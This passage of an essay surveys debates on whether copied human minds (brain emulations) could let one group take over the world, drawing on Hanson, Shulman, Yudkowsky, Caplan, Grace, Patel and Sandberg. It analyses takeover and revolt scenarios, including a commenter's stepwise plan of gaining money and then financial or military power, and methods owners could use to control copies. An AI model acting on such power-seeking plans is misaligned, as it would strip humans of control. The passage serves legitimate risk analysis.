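By the end of the example, the $200 million a year that human lawyers used to receive goes to the owners of the computers, and clients get twenty times as much legal work for the same money. Because total wealth has gone up, Hanson thinks almost everyone could be better off, provided people own a bit of everything. Someone with savings in shares and property could stop working and still get richer. In 1994, Hanson advised readers to diversify and to look for ways of selling part of their future wages before those wages fell.

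Most people own little besides their ability to work, so this is a big proviso. To help these people, Hanson would rather tax emulations and copies than ban them, and give the money to those who lose out. He admits in a footnote that, if you count every copy as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* predicts that very clever emulations would find a way to take humans' investment income too, and that humans would then die out unless the emulations chose to support them.

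The people chosen for copying would be another small group. If scanning a brain costs far more than copying an emulation, or if computers are so cheap that the first emulations run very fast, the first few people scanned gain experience that latecomers can't match. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen might then fill almost all jobs. He still expected something similar in 2016. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes the world of *The Age of Em* as having trillions of emulations, most of them copies of a few brilliant and hard-working people.

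This can happen without anyone seizing power, because every employer wants the best candidate. The copies might even be poor, since they would spend their pay on computers. Hanson adds that political delay would make it worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime and the first emulations would then be faster and easier to copy. He concludes that anyone who cares about equality should want emulation sooner.

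### War and peace

The angriest part of the 2008 debate was about whether the leader would use force. Hanson said Shulman's comments on this read like a "crazy paranoid rant", and soon wrote a post against what he called total tech wars.

Hanson argued that every new technology has winners and losers, so anyone can describe it as a war. A group that believes its rivals will stop at nothing refuses to trade with them or share anything, and the rivals notice and do the same. So a total war exists whenever a substantial group believes it does, and careless talk about one can help start it. Governments have also wasted a lot of money on technological races they wrongly thought they had to win. He saw nothing special about emulation. In 1994 he had granted that soldiers with saved states needn't fear death, but he counted this as one more case of cheaper labour, and cheaper labour doesn't settle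 whether attack is easier than defence.

Shulman denied that he was assuming everyone would expect war. He argued that states with nothing material to gain from peace will tend to be less peaceful, and that states that can safely disarm all the others will tend to do it. Miller added that war is rare today mostly because it is unprofitable. Among the Yanomamö of Brazil, he said, more than a third of men die in war. Hanson asked them to imagine leaders who thought the chance of war was low, and Miller said this reminded him of Neville Chamberlain.

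The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is some evidence for Hanson's view. The United States did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union, although the mathematician John von Neumann, as Miller noted, argued for a first strike. But Shulman's claim applies only when disarming a rival would be safe. It would not have been safe for the United States, which had few bombs and faced a huge Soviet army in Europe.

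Yudkowsky then distinguished three cases, which resolves much of the disagreement. If progress is smooth, nobody can pull away even when nobody shares technology. If it is steeper, a leader can pull away when rivals stop sharing, but not while they trade. If it jumps suddenly, whoever makes the next discovery can take over, regardless of what everyone did before. Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy works only in the second case. When progress is smooth, a warlike group gains too little to dominate, and when it jumps, the leader can take over even if everyone expected peace.

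Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer on emulation than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky granted that if emulations arrive while computers are too slow to run them quickly, the first ones will give nobody a special advantage. Hanson granted that if one group made the last breakthrough when emulations would already cost far less than human wages, it "could gain enormous wealth, to use as they saw fit", and might turn that wealth into overwhelming military power if it believed it was in a total war. Both therefore thought the price of computing when emulation first becomes scientifically possible would matter a great deal.

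If a human-scale model needs 10^19 operations per second, as estimated, one emulation running at human speed would need around 10,000 of the chips in a large AI cluster today, which would cost far more than any employee. If emulation came now, Hanson's gradual version would be the better guess. But emulation is probably decades away, and the exception he allowed becomes more likely as computing gets cheaper.

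A commenter named Tim on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that information technology is more winner-take-all than most technologies, because customers get locked in and an owner can keep a program secret by running it on its own servers. Hanson asked for arguments that emulation in particular would have such effects. The point about servers is strong, and Shulman's secretive firm would rely on that method.

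### Would the emulations revolt?

A takeover could also come from the emulated workers. In 1994 Hanson compared this to short people rising up one night and killing all the tall people. They don't, he argued, because they know that blond people might be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted emulations to live, work and borrow alongside everyone else, and thought it especially unwise to treat them as property. Shulman later pointed out that the victims of most genocides of the past century were an unusually prosperous minority, who were robbed as well as murdered. Humans living off their investments among billions of poor emulations would be such a minority.

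Shulman raised the same worry with his example of the Alices, millions of copied programmers facing deletion. Hanson replied that owners could avoid a revolt in many ways. They could fit computers with devices that disable them when a loan isn't repaid, scatter the copies, bring in replacements gradually, or train one family of copies in several trades so that it never became obsolete all at once. They could pick minds that had never rebelled, even in simulated revolts. Other copies of the same person could own the hardware and shut it off.

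When Shulman repeated that this kind of control could also help build a singleton, Hanson replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and neither practice has led to a totalitarian regime. That is a fair answer for most of his list. But running a worker through simulated rebellions to see what they would do goes far beyond checking a work history, and it would be very valuable to a dictator.

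### Caplan's objections

Hanson's *The Age of Em* offers "a reasonable hope" that humans would live on as the retirees of the new economy, because emulations would share banks and courts with humans and wouldn't want to wreck those institutions. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks emulations would be harmless for a different reason, which is that their owners would breed them for obedience. But he thinks Hanson's own scenario would end in slaughter. In his review on Econlib, he argued that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the humans' property, the chance over the year would be about 40 per cent.

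That sum assumes about a hundred generations in the year. With a thousandfold speed-up and 25 years to a generation, there would be forty, and the chance would be 18 per cent. It also assumes that earlier generations don't affect the risk in later ones, though habits of respecting property might grow stronger with age. Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he said he had never meant to offer much reassurance and could say little about what came after the year or two that the era would last. He is confident that no single team would take over, but evidently not that everybody else would be safe. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson, in their public debate that October, had put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year at 30 per cent. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent.

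Caplan's second complaint was about Hanson's assumption that an emulation economy would double every month, which he called the book's "single craziest claim". Hanson based the assumption partly on 3D printers, which can already make about half their own parts in three days, and partly on history, because growth sped up by similar factors when farming and then industry arrived. Caplan argued that zoning laws, scarce minerals and any task that emulations did badly would slow everything down, and that faster growth would keep running into new bottlenecks. He said he would be amazed if emulation even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied that earlier economies had overcome their bottlenecks, and asked whether obstacles would hold when removing them "might quickly allow a city or nation to dominate the world".

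This is awkward for Hanson's argument, because an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which is roughly the lead he gives the front-runner. If one country started growing this fast a year before the others, it would dwarf them. Hanson can answer that slow customers and regulators would use up much of the lead, and that foreign investors would own part of the boom. But even with a two-month lead, the country's economy would quadruple before the others started to catch up. The bottlenecks Caplan describes would protect the rest of the world more than anything in Hanson's growth model.

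The two also argued at length about slavery. Caplan (2016) expects most people to feel little sympathy for emulations, so the law wouldn't protect them, and owners would copy docile people and use threats to make them work. An owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death pressure, see how much they could do, and punish every other copy that did less. He had already cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly.

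Caplan set out this reasoning after Hanson, at Caplan's urging, had reviewed the literature on slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. Hanson found that threats of pain suit rowing and picking cotton, while owners of slaves in complex jobs usually gave them some freedom and a share of what they earned. He expects debt to serve the same purpose for most emulations. The first people scanned would also be successful volunteers, who would not sign up for slavery. Hanson's history was a little hasty, and Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calls some of his statements simply wrong. The 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as slaves, well above the 10 per cent or so that Hanson gave for the American South. These errors don't undermine the economic argument. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also points out that the most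 productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asks Caplan to name some who are.

In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey argued that an owner who checked on ordinary emulated workers once a day would see them once every three or four years of the workers' time. The fastest managers would do something like millennia of work between inspections. McCluskey couldn't see what would stop emulations from founding their own companies and getting rich before humans could react. If Caplan is right that emulations would be docile, that danger shrinks. But Shulman's conspirators would also need a workforce that never disobeys, so obedient emulations are only safe for everyone if many different people own them.

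### Is the crowded economy a catastrophe anyway?

Some people, most clearly Alexander, accept Hanson's forecast and are horrified by it. In passages Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Alexander predicts that competition would strip away whatever in a person doesn't help with the job, starting with sexual desire and wandering thoughts. Emulations would be drugged and altered until they had no more inner life worth having than a car. Eventually even the owners and customers might be automated, and the economy would carry on with nobody left to benefit from it.

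Hanson answers that people who take breaks get more done, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that love and office politics help people get ahead. Alexander holds down a demanding job and writes constantly, and Hanson thinks an emulation economy would want many copies of him much as he is. Poor emulations also needn't be hungry, sick or dirty, since a pleasant virtual room costs next to nothing. This is a reasonable description of the first emulations but less convincing about later ones, because once engineers can edit minds, they can look for versions that keep the useful habits and drop the rest. Hanson says he isn't offering long-term assurances.

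Caplan avoids the problem by doubting that emulations would be conscious. If they aren't, he thinks an economy of docile slaves would be a great outcome, because humans would be fabulously rich and the slaves would feel nothing. If he is wrong, the same economy would contain more suffering than all of human history. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complains that Caplan and Alexander both expect competition to "devolve into hell" unless moral feeling holds it back.

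The disagreement matters here because people who dread the competitive future have a reason to prevent it by force. Shulman argued in 2008 that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians with a lead in emulation might all decide to take control, knowing that the likely alternative was Hanson's world. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", since nothing in it would stop people from torturing the minds they owned or wasting the universe's resources in a race to claim them. If no project could get far enough ahead to take over, he hoped that emulations would set up a central authority under majority vote. Hanson agreed that a singleton might be worth having if people could choose the kind they wanted, but was wary of the war it might take to create one.

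## The objection that clever people do not rule the world

Hanson's case against a takeover rests on how markets work. Many people doubt a takeover for a simpler reason, which is that the world already contains extremely clever people and none of them rules it. If intelligence could win that much power, they argue, somebody would surely have won it by now.

The objection came up in a long online argument that began over whether companies already count as superhuman intelligences. One commenter claimed that if they were copied many times and run at ten times human speed, they would probably take over the world in one to ten years, and that a versatile team of competent people would need less than six months. The commenter's obvious plan was to earn money, build and buy companies, and then go after financial, lobbying or military power. They thought it would be better to spend a year planning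 first, which would take about five weeks of calendar time at that speed.

Another commenter pointed out that extremely competent people already hold powerful positions without controlling the world. Nor do the people who solve problems two or three times faster than most of us, though perhaps nobody is ten times faster. If the plan were that easy, some person or team would have carried it out at ordinary speed, over ten to fifty years. A few people have taken over single countries in about that time. But power gets harder to gain the more of it you have, and even the United States and China can't dictate terms to everyone else.

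A good way to test the claim is to convert fast years into ordinary ones. At a tenfold speed-up, a mind does ten to a hundred years of thinking in one to ten years. An ambitious person gets perhaps fifty years of thinking in a working life, so if thinking time were all that mattered, many people would already have had enough to seize power. But the conversion ignores rivals, who would have five years rather than fifty to notice the faster mind's scheming. It also ignores the copies, which were half of the original claim.

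The remark about power getting harder to gain is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how clever anyone is. Countries that tolerate a strong neighbour often unite against one that is about to dominate them. A third commenter asked why rivals wouldn't have the same technology. The first commenter largely conceded this, saying that several competing teams would probably produce something like Hanson's economy, but considered that outcome just as dangerous as a takeover.

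### The argument step by step

Written out, the objection goes like this:

1. If thinking much better than other people were enough to gain control of the world, some very clever person would have gained it.
2. Many very clever people have lived, and none of them has gained it.
3. So thinking much better than other people is not enough.
4. A team of emulations would have the same sort of advantage that clever people have, and not a vastly bigger one.
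5. So a team of emulations would not have enough of an advantage either.

The conclusion about people follows from the two claims before it, but the conclusion about emulations also depends on the claim that their advantage resembles a clever person's. Most of the replies are arguments against that claim.

The argument is also weaker evidence about cleverness than it seems. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so the same reasoning would show that wealth, charm and large armies aren't enough to take power either. To learn about intelligence itself, we have to look at how much power and success clever people get on a smaller scale.

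François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks extra intelligence stops helping after a certain point, even in science. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that a person with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact in their field than a person with an IQ of 130. His examples are the physicist Richard Feynman, who reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and scored 124. If Chollet is right, nobody will rule the world through genius alone, but a project that can copy people wouldn't need a genius to copy. Around 2 per cent of people score 130 or more, so it would have plenty of candidates.

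### What one clever person can do alone

Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) gives the most careful version of the objection. (X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) Grace wrote about AI systems somewhat more capable than people, but the argument fits emulations even better, because an emulation starts out exactly as clever as the person scanned.

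Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but hardly any of it is his own. He relies on discoveries shared by Alice and everyone since, and on the banks, markets and messaging that let strangers work together. Grace writes that without these, human-level intelligence gets you a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

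So a person twice as clever as anybody else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. Grace thinks anyone who expects one slightly superhuman mind to outdo a project like that is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

The same arithmetic makes a team of copies look more formidable. If the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people three years, it used 300,000 person-years. On the middle estimates, the computers assumed for 2026 could run at most 10,000 emulations, which would need thirty years to do that much work. A million emulations would need less than four months. Much of the original labour went into building and running factories, which emulations couldn't do just by thinking, so this comparison of headcounts isn't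 a forecast. But it does show that Grace's factor of a hundred thousand would no longer protect the world if there were a hundred thousand clever minds instead of one.

Grace also argues that intelligence is only one of many advantages that help people gain power, along with money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world, and clever people seem to earn only modestly more than average. Grace also notes that writers, actors and comedians, who show off their cleverness, get very rich and famous more often than scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions, though you might expect the opposite if intelligence were so useful for strategy.

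Suppose Charlotte is cleverer than David, but David starts with more control over money and people. Grace knows of no reason to think that Charlotte must end up ahead. A cleverer person may run out of time. If David starts a hundred times richer and earns 5 per cent a year on his wealth, and Charlotte earns 10 per cent, she needs 99 years to catch up. A human Charlotte would probably die before then. An emulated Charlotte could live that long, but thinking faster would not make her investments pay out any sooner.

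Grace points out that a person's power also depends on whether others employ them, listen to them, pay them or give them a vote, and that humans might refuse all of this to AI systems. If somebody owns an emulation, its wages go to the owner. This is a good reason not to worry much about clever emulated workers who have no rights, but not a reason to worry less about someone who owns a million of them. In Shulman's private version of the takeover, the copies run the firm themselves, so they would at least control the money they earned.

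### Thought is only one ingredient

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED, Kevin Kelly (2017) attacks "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything already published. That takes experiments, many of which give contradictory results and call for more experiments. Likewise, physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up discovery significantly, and says he could be wrong about the rest, but he expects the physical world to largely determine how fast it goes.

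This objection is strong against the idea that a fast team could invent a decisive weapon over a weekend, but much weaker against a team using existing weapons and science. Shulman's national project starts with an army, and it needs no new physics to replace its soldiers and police with loyal copies.

Kelly also doubts that anybody will run a human-like mind on silicon at a useful speed. In theory any computer can do what any other can, he argues, but the theory assumes unlimited time and memory, which real machines lack. That is a fair warning about how much computing time and memory an emulation might need. Kelly also claims that very human-like thought needs very human-like tissue, in which case it would be cheaper to make a person, which takes only nine months. But a baby takes about 25 years to become an engineer, and avoiding that wait is the main reason to copy an existing one. If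 Kelly is right about the tissue, fast emulations are impossible and the question of whether they could seize power does not arise, but the limits on time and memory don't show that he is right.

His most useful point is that minds can't be ranked on a single scale from stupid to clever. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is very bad at nearly everything else. People's abilities are less uneven, but a brilliant physicist may still be bad at judging the mood of a group. So the observation that clever people don't rule the world may hold only for people who are clever at physics.

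### Authority on loan

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone who asked that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person said that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

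Patel thinks these leaders are obviously competent and clever, but he also thinks his definition had turned intelligence into another word for power. This is a problem for many arguments about takeover. If intelligence just means getting what you want, more intelligent minds will get more power by definition, and we learn nothing about what would happen to a copied engineer. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel guesses that extreme power may be even less correlated with this kind of intelligence than with height.

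Patel thinks games are partly why people confuse intelligence with power. Go and Diplomacy (a board game about alliances and betrayal) are designed to reward strategic reasoning, so the better reasoner usually wins. In politics, a worse reasoner may win because they already control a government. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. Trump has power because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives its president a lot of authority.

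Other people grant this kind of power, and they can take it back. A president who loses an election loses power without becoming any less clever. This seems to me the best of the three versions of the objection, because it explains why cleverness brings so little power, while Grace mostly just observes that this is so. It also applies to speed, since doing a thousand years of thinking in one year won't by itself make a general obey you.

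### Are human differences too small to count?

A common reply is that geniuses are too similar to everyone else for their failure to rule the world to be informative. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on Slate Star Codex, considers whether the gap between a mouse and an average person is immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. It also considers the idea that people differ in intelligence because they carry different numbers of harmful mutations. If that's right, comparing people shows how damage impairs a brain, which is poor evidence about what a better-designed mind could do.

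Yudkowsky used a similar comparison against Chollet, arguing that humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially cleverer, and that they control the future of chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online post, sets out this comparison and then raises doubts about it. Grace would answer that humans' control comes from shared and accumulated discoveries, and that Alice alone in the Stone Age was not much better off than a chimpanzee.

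Grace also denies that people are all alike. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, where a player with a 400-point lead scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Rough online guesses put the gap between random moves and amateur play at 400 to 2,800 points, so the range among humans may be as large as that gap. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach champion level until 1997. If people differ this much in the skills that matter for power, similarity can't explain why the cleverest people have so little power.

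Mice, chimpanzees and chess ratings are evidence about better minds, but the first emulations would only be faster. The reply is still right that human differences are small in speed alone. A person who thinks three times faster than another is ahead by about one and a half doublings, while an emulation that thinks a thousand times faster is ahead by about ten.

| If each doubling of speed raises a person's influence by | Someone 3 times faster has | Someone 1,000 times faster has |
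|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.3 times the influence | 6 times |
| 50 per cent | 1.9 times | 58 times |

These percentages are invented, and the pattern might not hold for ten doublings. But they show why quick people are weak evidence. Differences in wealth, luck and ambition would make it hard to tell 1.3 times from 1.9 times, yet the two lead to very different results at high speed. A thousandfold speed-up also needn't bring a thousandfold increase in power, and even 58 times an ordinary person's influence is much less than a president's.

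### One ambitious person, many times over

Copying is a bigger difference than speed, because no genius has ever been able to make copies of themselves. An ambitious genius has to recruit helpers, who are usually less able and always have aims of their own.

Grace tests the argument for an AI takeover by rewriting it about corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from everyone else's and do things no individual could, but few people expect one to destroy the world. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that a corporation contains only a small part of humanity, that its staff only partly share its values, and that it loses a lot to poor coordination. Someone in the online argument similarly said that organisations would work far better if they could brainwash employees into caring only about the organisation. Copies of one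 committed person might come close to that without any brainwashing. The record of companies would then be a poor guide to what the copies could achieve, though it would be quite a good one if they quarrelled like ordinary employees.

Few geniuses have ever tried to rule the world, which also weakens the objection. If a thousand brilliant people had made serious attempts and all had failed, we could be confident that each one's chance of success was below one per cent. If only ten had tried, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of all ten failing even if each had a one-in-four chance of success. We don't know how many have tried, but the number is surely much smaller than the number of geniuses.

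Grace explains that few people try to take over the world because most goals don't require it. Control of the universe would probably help somebody who wanted a good romance, but getting it would take far more effort than the goal needs. This weakens the objection by explaining why clever people haven't taken over, but it also suggests that most emulated people wouldn't try. That protection disappears if a project scans people chosen for their ambition, or for their loyalty to an ambitious government.

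A project could also copy people other than physicists. Patel himself says that whatever skills and drives Trump has "could be embodied in a digital mind". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay imagines thousands of nearly identical AI instances that combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Today these talents usually belong to different people, and the one with authority may have little idea what the physicist could do with it. An emulation project could scan a physicist and a politician and have their copies work together, though it would then have to reconcile their aims.

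However, copying a politician would not copy the office. If engineers scanned a sitting president and started a thousand copies, the courts and the army would still recognize only the original as president. The copies would keep the president's charm, memory for names and sense of what a crowd wants to hear, but they would have to earn their authority again.

Copies of a mind would have some advantages in winning voters' support. Grace expects people to distrust AI systems whose values nobody understands, whereas voters would already know the person the copies came from. A thousand copies could also hold a thousand conversations at once. Running them faster would help much less, because voters listen at ordinary speed.

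### Many minds instead of one great one

Grace thinks that whether AI systems could take over probably depends on how much thinking they do in total. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. An emulation project would start near the bottom of this range. Ten thousand emulations would be about one for every 800,000 people alive. This ratio understates their relative capability, because the project would have picked its best people and most of humanity isn't working on research or politics.

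Jenner and Treutlein would answer that this is only the starting point. They expect people to keep building more capable AI systems until some could overpower everyone, so they don't think it matters much whether the earliest ones can. The same reasoning applies to emulations as computers get cheaper. It's a convincing argument that there will eventually be enough copied minds to matter, but it doesn't show that one group will own them, because by the time one project can run a billion copies, its rivals may be running as many.

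Patel ends up closer to the people he criticises than his title suggests. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. But Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks this helped it build a global empire. He also cites the economist Garett Jones on IQ scores, which correlate with success much more strongly for nations than for individuals. On this account, individuals gain little from being clever, but a country full of clever people can dominate others. A single owner who could make a million copies of Trevithick would have a country's worth of inventors.

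Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and that no single AI will outthink the world. That concedes a lot, because if emulated workers let firms do the same, human workers would lose most of their bargaining power and the owners of the copied minds would get the money, which is most of what Shulman's private team would need. One reader objected that outcompeting people isn't so different from outthinking them, since Amazon beats its rivals largely through careful thinking about its supply chain.

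The danger depends on how many owners the copies have. If there are thousands, Patel's forecast looks like Hanson's, and each firm still needs customers, courts and a government that lets it trade. If there is only one, "normal" competition could end in something like a takeover. Britain's inventors had no common plan, competed with one another and sold their machines abroad, so other countries could learn from them, whereas a million copies working for one owner could keep their inventions to themselves.

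## The view that timing and computer security decide the danger

Events long before the first emulation may decide whether copied minds end up with one owner or with thousands. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the problems leading up to emulation. They think emulation would be safer if it came soon, while computers are still slow, and perhaps also if technicians scanned brains before neuroscientists fully understood them. They also think the danger depends heavily on whether computer owners can stop others from stealing computing time.

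### Slow computers and hardware overhangs

Emulation needs a scan, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and enough computing power to run it. If computing power comes last, the first emulation will use nearly all the hardware its makers can afford. They won't be able to run a thousand copies or speed it up a thousandfold, and the number of emulations will grow only as computing gets cheaper. If neuroscience comes last, computers will have kept improving for years after becoming powerful enough to run an emulation. This surplus of computing power, called a hardware overhang, lets the makers run many copies, or very fast ones, as soon as the model works.

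Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarises a talk given with Shulman, originally made this argument about AI. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a matching improvement in AI, so the two suspected that AI was waiting for rare insights. Hiring more people wouldn't bring them much sooner, because ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten. If the insights came late, there would already be far more hardware than AI needed, and progress would be sudden. AI has since advanced largely by using more hardware, so the argument fits AI less well now. But Sandberg pointed out that it also applies to emulation if neuroscience turns out to be the hard part.

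Suppose neuroscientists could discover the last rule they need for a working model either early, when the available computers can run ten emulations at human speed, or later, when computers can run ten million. If hardware grows by 86 per cent a year, the faster of Grace's two rates, the two dates are only 22 years apart. At the slower rate of 25 per cent, they are 62 years apart.

| Time since the discovery | Emulations after an early discovery | Emulations after a late discovery |
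|---|---|---|
| First day | 10 | 10 million |
| 5 years | 220 | 220 million |
| 10 years | 5,000 | 5 billion |

Even if they never rested, the first ten emulations would work only as many hours as about forty full-time employees. Governments and employers would have a decade to see how emulations behaved before there were enough of them to fill a small town. After the late discovery, a workforce as large as a medium-sized country's would appear on the first day, before anyone had time to write a law about it.

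The table leaves out improvements in software. If engineers made the large savings in computing that Hanson expected, the same machines that ran ten emulations could run ten thousand. So slow computers don't guarantee a slow start, but they make one more likely, because ten emulations would add very little to the search for such savings, and human engineers would have to find most of them at the ordinary pace.

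### Which part will come last

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate how likely an overhang is. The model generates 100,000 possible histories from random guesses about how much computing a brain needs, how fast computers improve, and how long scanning and neuroscience take. Emulation arrives before 2064 in half of the histories where it arrives at all. Computing power is the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When the model uses a different record of past computer performance, neuroscience comes last in 51 per cent of cases and computing power in 32 per cent.

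Sandberg also estimated how many emulations a million dollars would run when the technology arrived. If computing power came last, it would never run more than one. If scanning or neuroscience came last, the most typical results were below a thousand, but the top quarter reached several billion. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases and warned that the model mostly combines one person's guesses. It is still useful for showing how much the number varies with the order in which these advances arrive.

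The order also affects how much warning people get. If computing power comes last, researchers will emulate small animals first, and everybody will be able to see that humans are next. But a breakthrough in neuroscience could come after decades of apparent failure, when most people have stopped paying attention.

The advice that sooner is safer therefore needs qualifying. In Sandberg's model, emulation tends to arrive early when scanning or neuroscience is the last to be ready, so an early arrival can come with a large overhang. This could happen if the brain turns out to be easy to emulate and existing computers are already more than enough. The argument does support speeding up the science relative to the hardware, because each year gained means less spare computing power when emulation arrives. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) likewise recommends doing the research as soon as possible,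 while limited computing power still acts as a natural barrier.

If emulation arrived today, there would be no overhang. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. It also estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. But Schons, whom the memo quotes, guesses that the first human emulation might come in the late 2040s, and could be 20 to 50 years away. If the capacity of the world's chips grew at Grace's two rates until 2048, they could run 270,000 or 1.7 billion emulations. So if emulation arrives at its natural pace, there will probably be a large overhang.

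### Scanning before understanding

Eckersley and Sandberg's second suggestion concerns whose minds would run on this hardware. If scanning works years before anyone can turn a scan into a mind, laboratories can collect scans in the meantime and start many different people at once when the neuroscience is ready. If scanning comes last, the first person scanned may be the only one available, and Sandberg warns in his model report that a few brains might then serve as templates for many emulations. With room for ten million emulations, a thousand scans would give an average of ten thousand copies each, while a single scan would give ten million copies of one person. The larger collection makes it less likely that one person's aims, or one owner's choice of person, will dominate the first generation.

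Eckersley and Sandberg hold this view less firmly than the one about slow computers, and it is hard to meet the conditions of both. If scans have to wait for neuroscience, then neuroscience is arriving late and an overhang of computing power builds up. The safest order would be scanning, then neuroscience, then computing power, but nobody controls the timing of all three.

A scan made too early might also be useless. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that technicians could destroy a brain while scanning it and learn afterwards that they had missed a molecule that mattered. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They also doubt that anyone will ever record the activity of individual cells throughout a living human brain, so the missing knowledge will probably have to come from animals and from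 neurons grown in a dish. Human brains are therefore quite likely to be scanned before they are understood, and those scans may lack details that an emulation needs.

### The case against hurrying

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against speeding up emulation research, even though doing so seems to make sense if emulation is safer when it comes early. Its author thinks the world is on course to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, and that AGI would most likely wipe out humanity. The author would welcome a finished human emulation, because an emulated person with human values might be able to prevent this. The paper opposes the research because researchers will be able to emulate parts of a brain long before they can emulate all of it.

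A partial emulation might be an accurate long-term model of one neuron, or a good account of how a patch of cortex learns. AI developers could build it into their own systems and get some of the brain's abilities without its values. The author thinks that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would do harm, and that a project that makes any progress will most likely end up in that range.

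The author doubts that anyone could avoid the problem by copying brains without understanding them. Researchers would have to test their methods on small pieces of brain, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex. A single secret project would need so many people and skills that its results would probably get out. Filling the gaps with machine learning, which is tempting when data are scarce, makes things worse, because it is easier to train a model to be useful than to be human. The result might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then gradually turn into something else. Such a change would also be a problem for anyone planning a takeover with copies of a person chosen for their loyalty, because the loyalty has to last.

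The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI and $100 million is a small part of neuroscience. According to the case against emulation, few ideas have indeed passed from brains to AI so far, but this is likely to change if a project gets close to success. The two claims are compatible. A little early work is probably harmless, but it would not bring emulation forward by the decades needed to shrink the overhang. A programme large enough to do that would be much more likely to produce something AI developers wanted. One company, Flourish, already has $500 million and is looking for what one of its neuroscientists calls the "core algorithm" of the brain.

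Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the emulation researcher Randal Koene took a more relaxed view. They concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because copying a brain doesn't necessarily require a better theory of how it thinks. There is some common ground on mapping the brain's wiring. The replies to critics of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* say the argument isn't mainly about projects that only do this mapping, and express doubt that such a project could produce an emulation by itself. Eckersley and Sandberg would like to see the mapping done early.

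Hurrying to develop emulations may come too late. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expected that emulations, if anyone ever makes them, will probably come in the distant future or after AGI. Even with AGI's help, according to the memo, the first human emulation would take about a year or more, since neurons need months to mature in the laboratory and technicians need months to prepare and scan a brain. The overhang would then be enormous, because the world would have built huge numbers of chips for AI. But emulations would gain less from it, because they would be competing with AI systems that, according to the memo, will probably do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply. Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, also thought a world of emulations would not stay that way for long, though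 emulations might help people build safe AI.

### When computing time can be stolen

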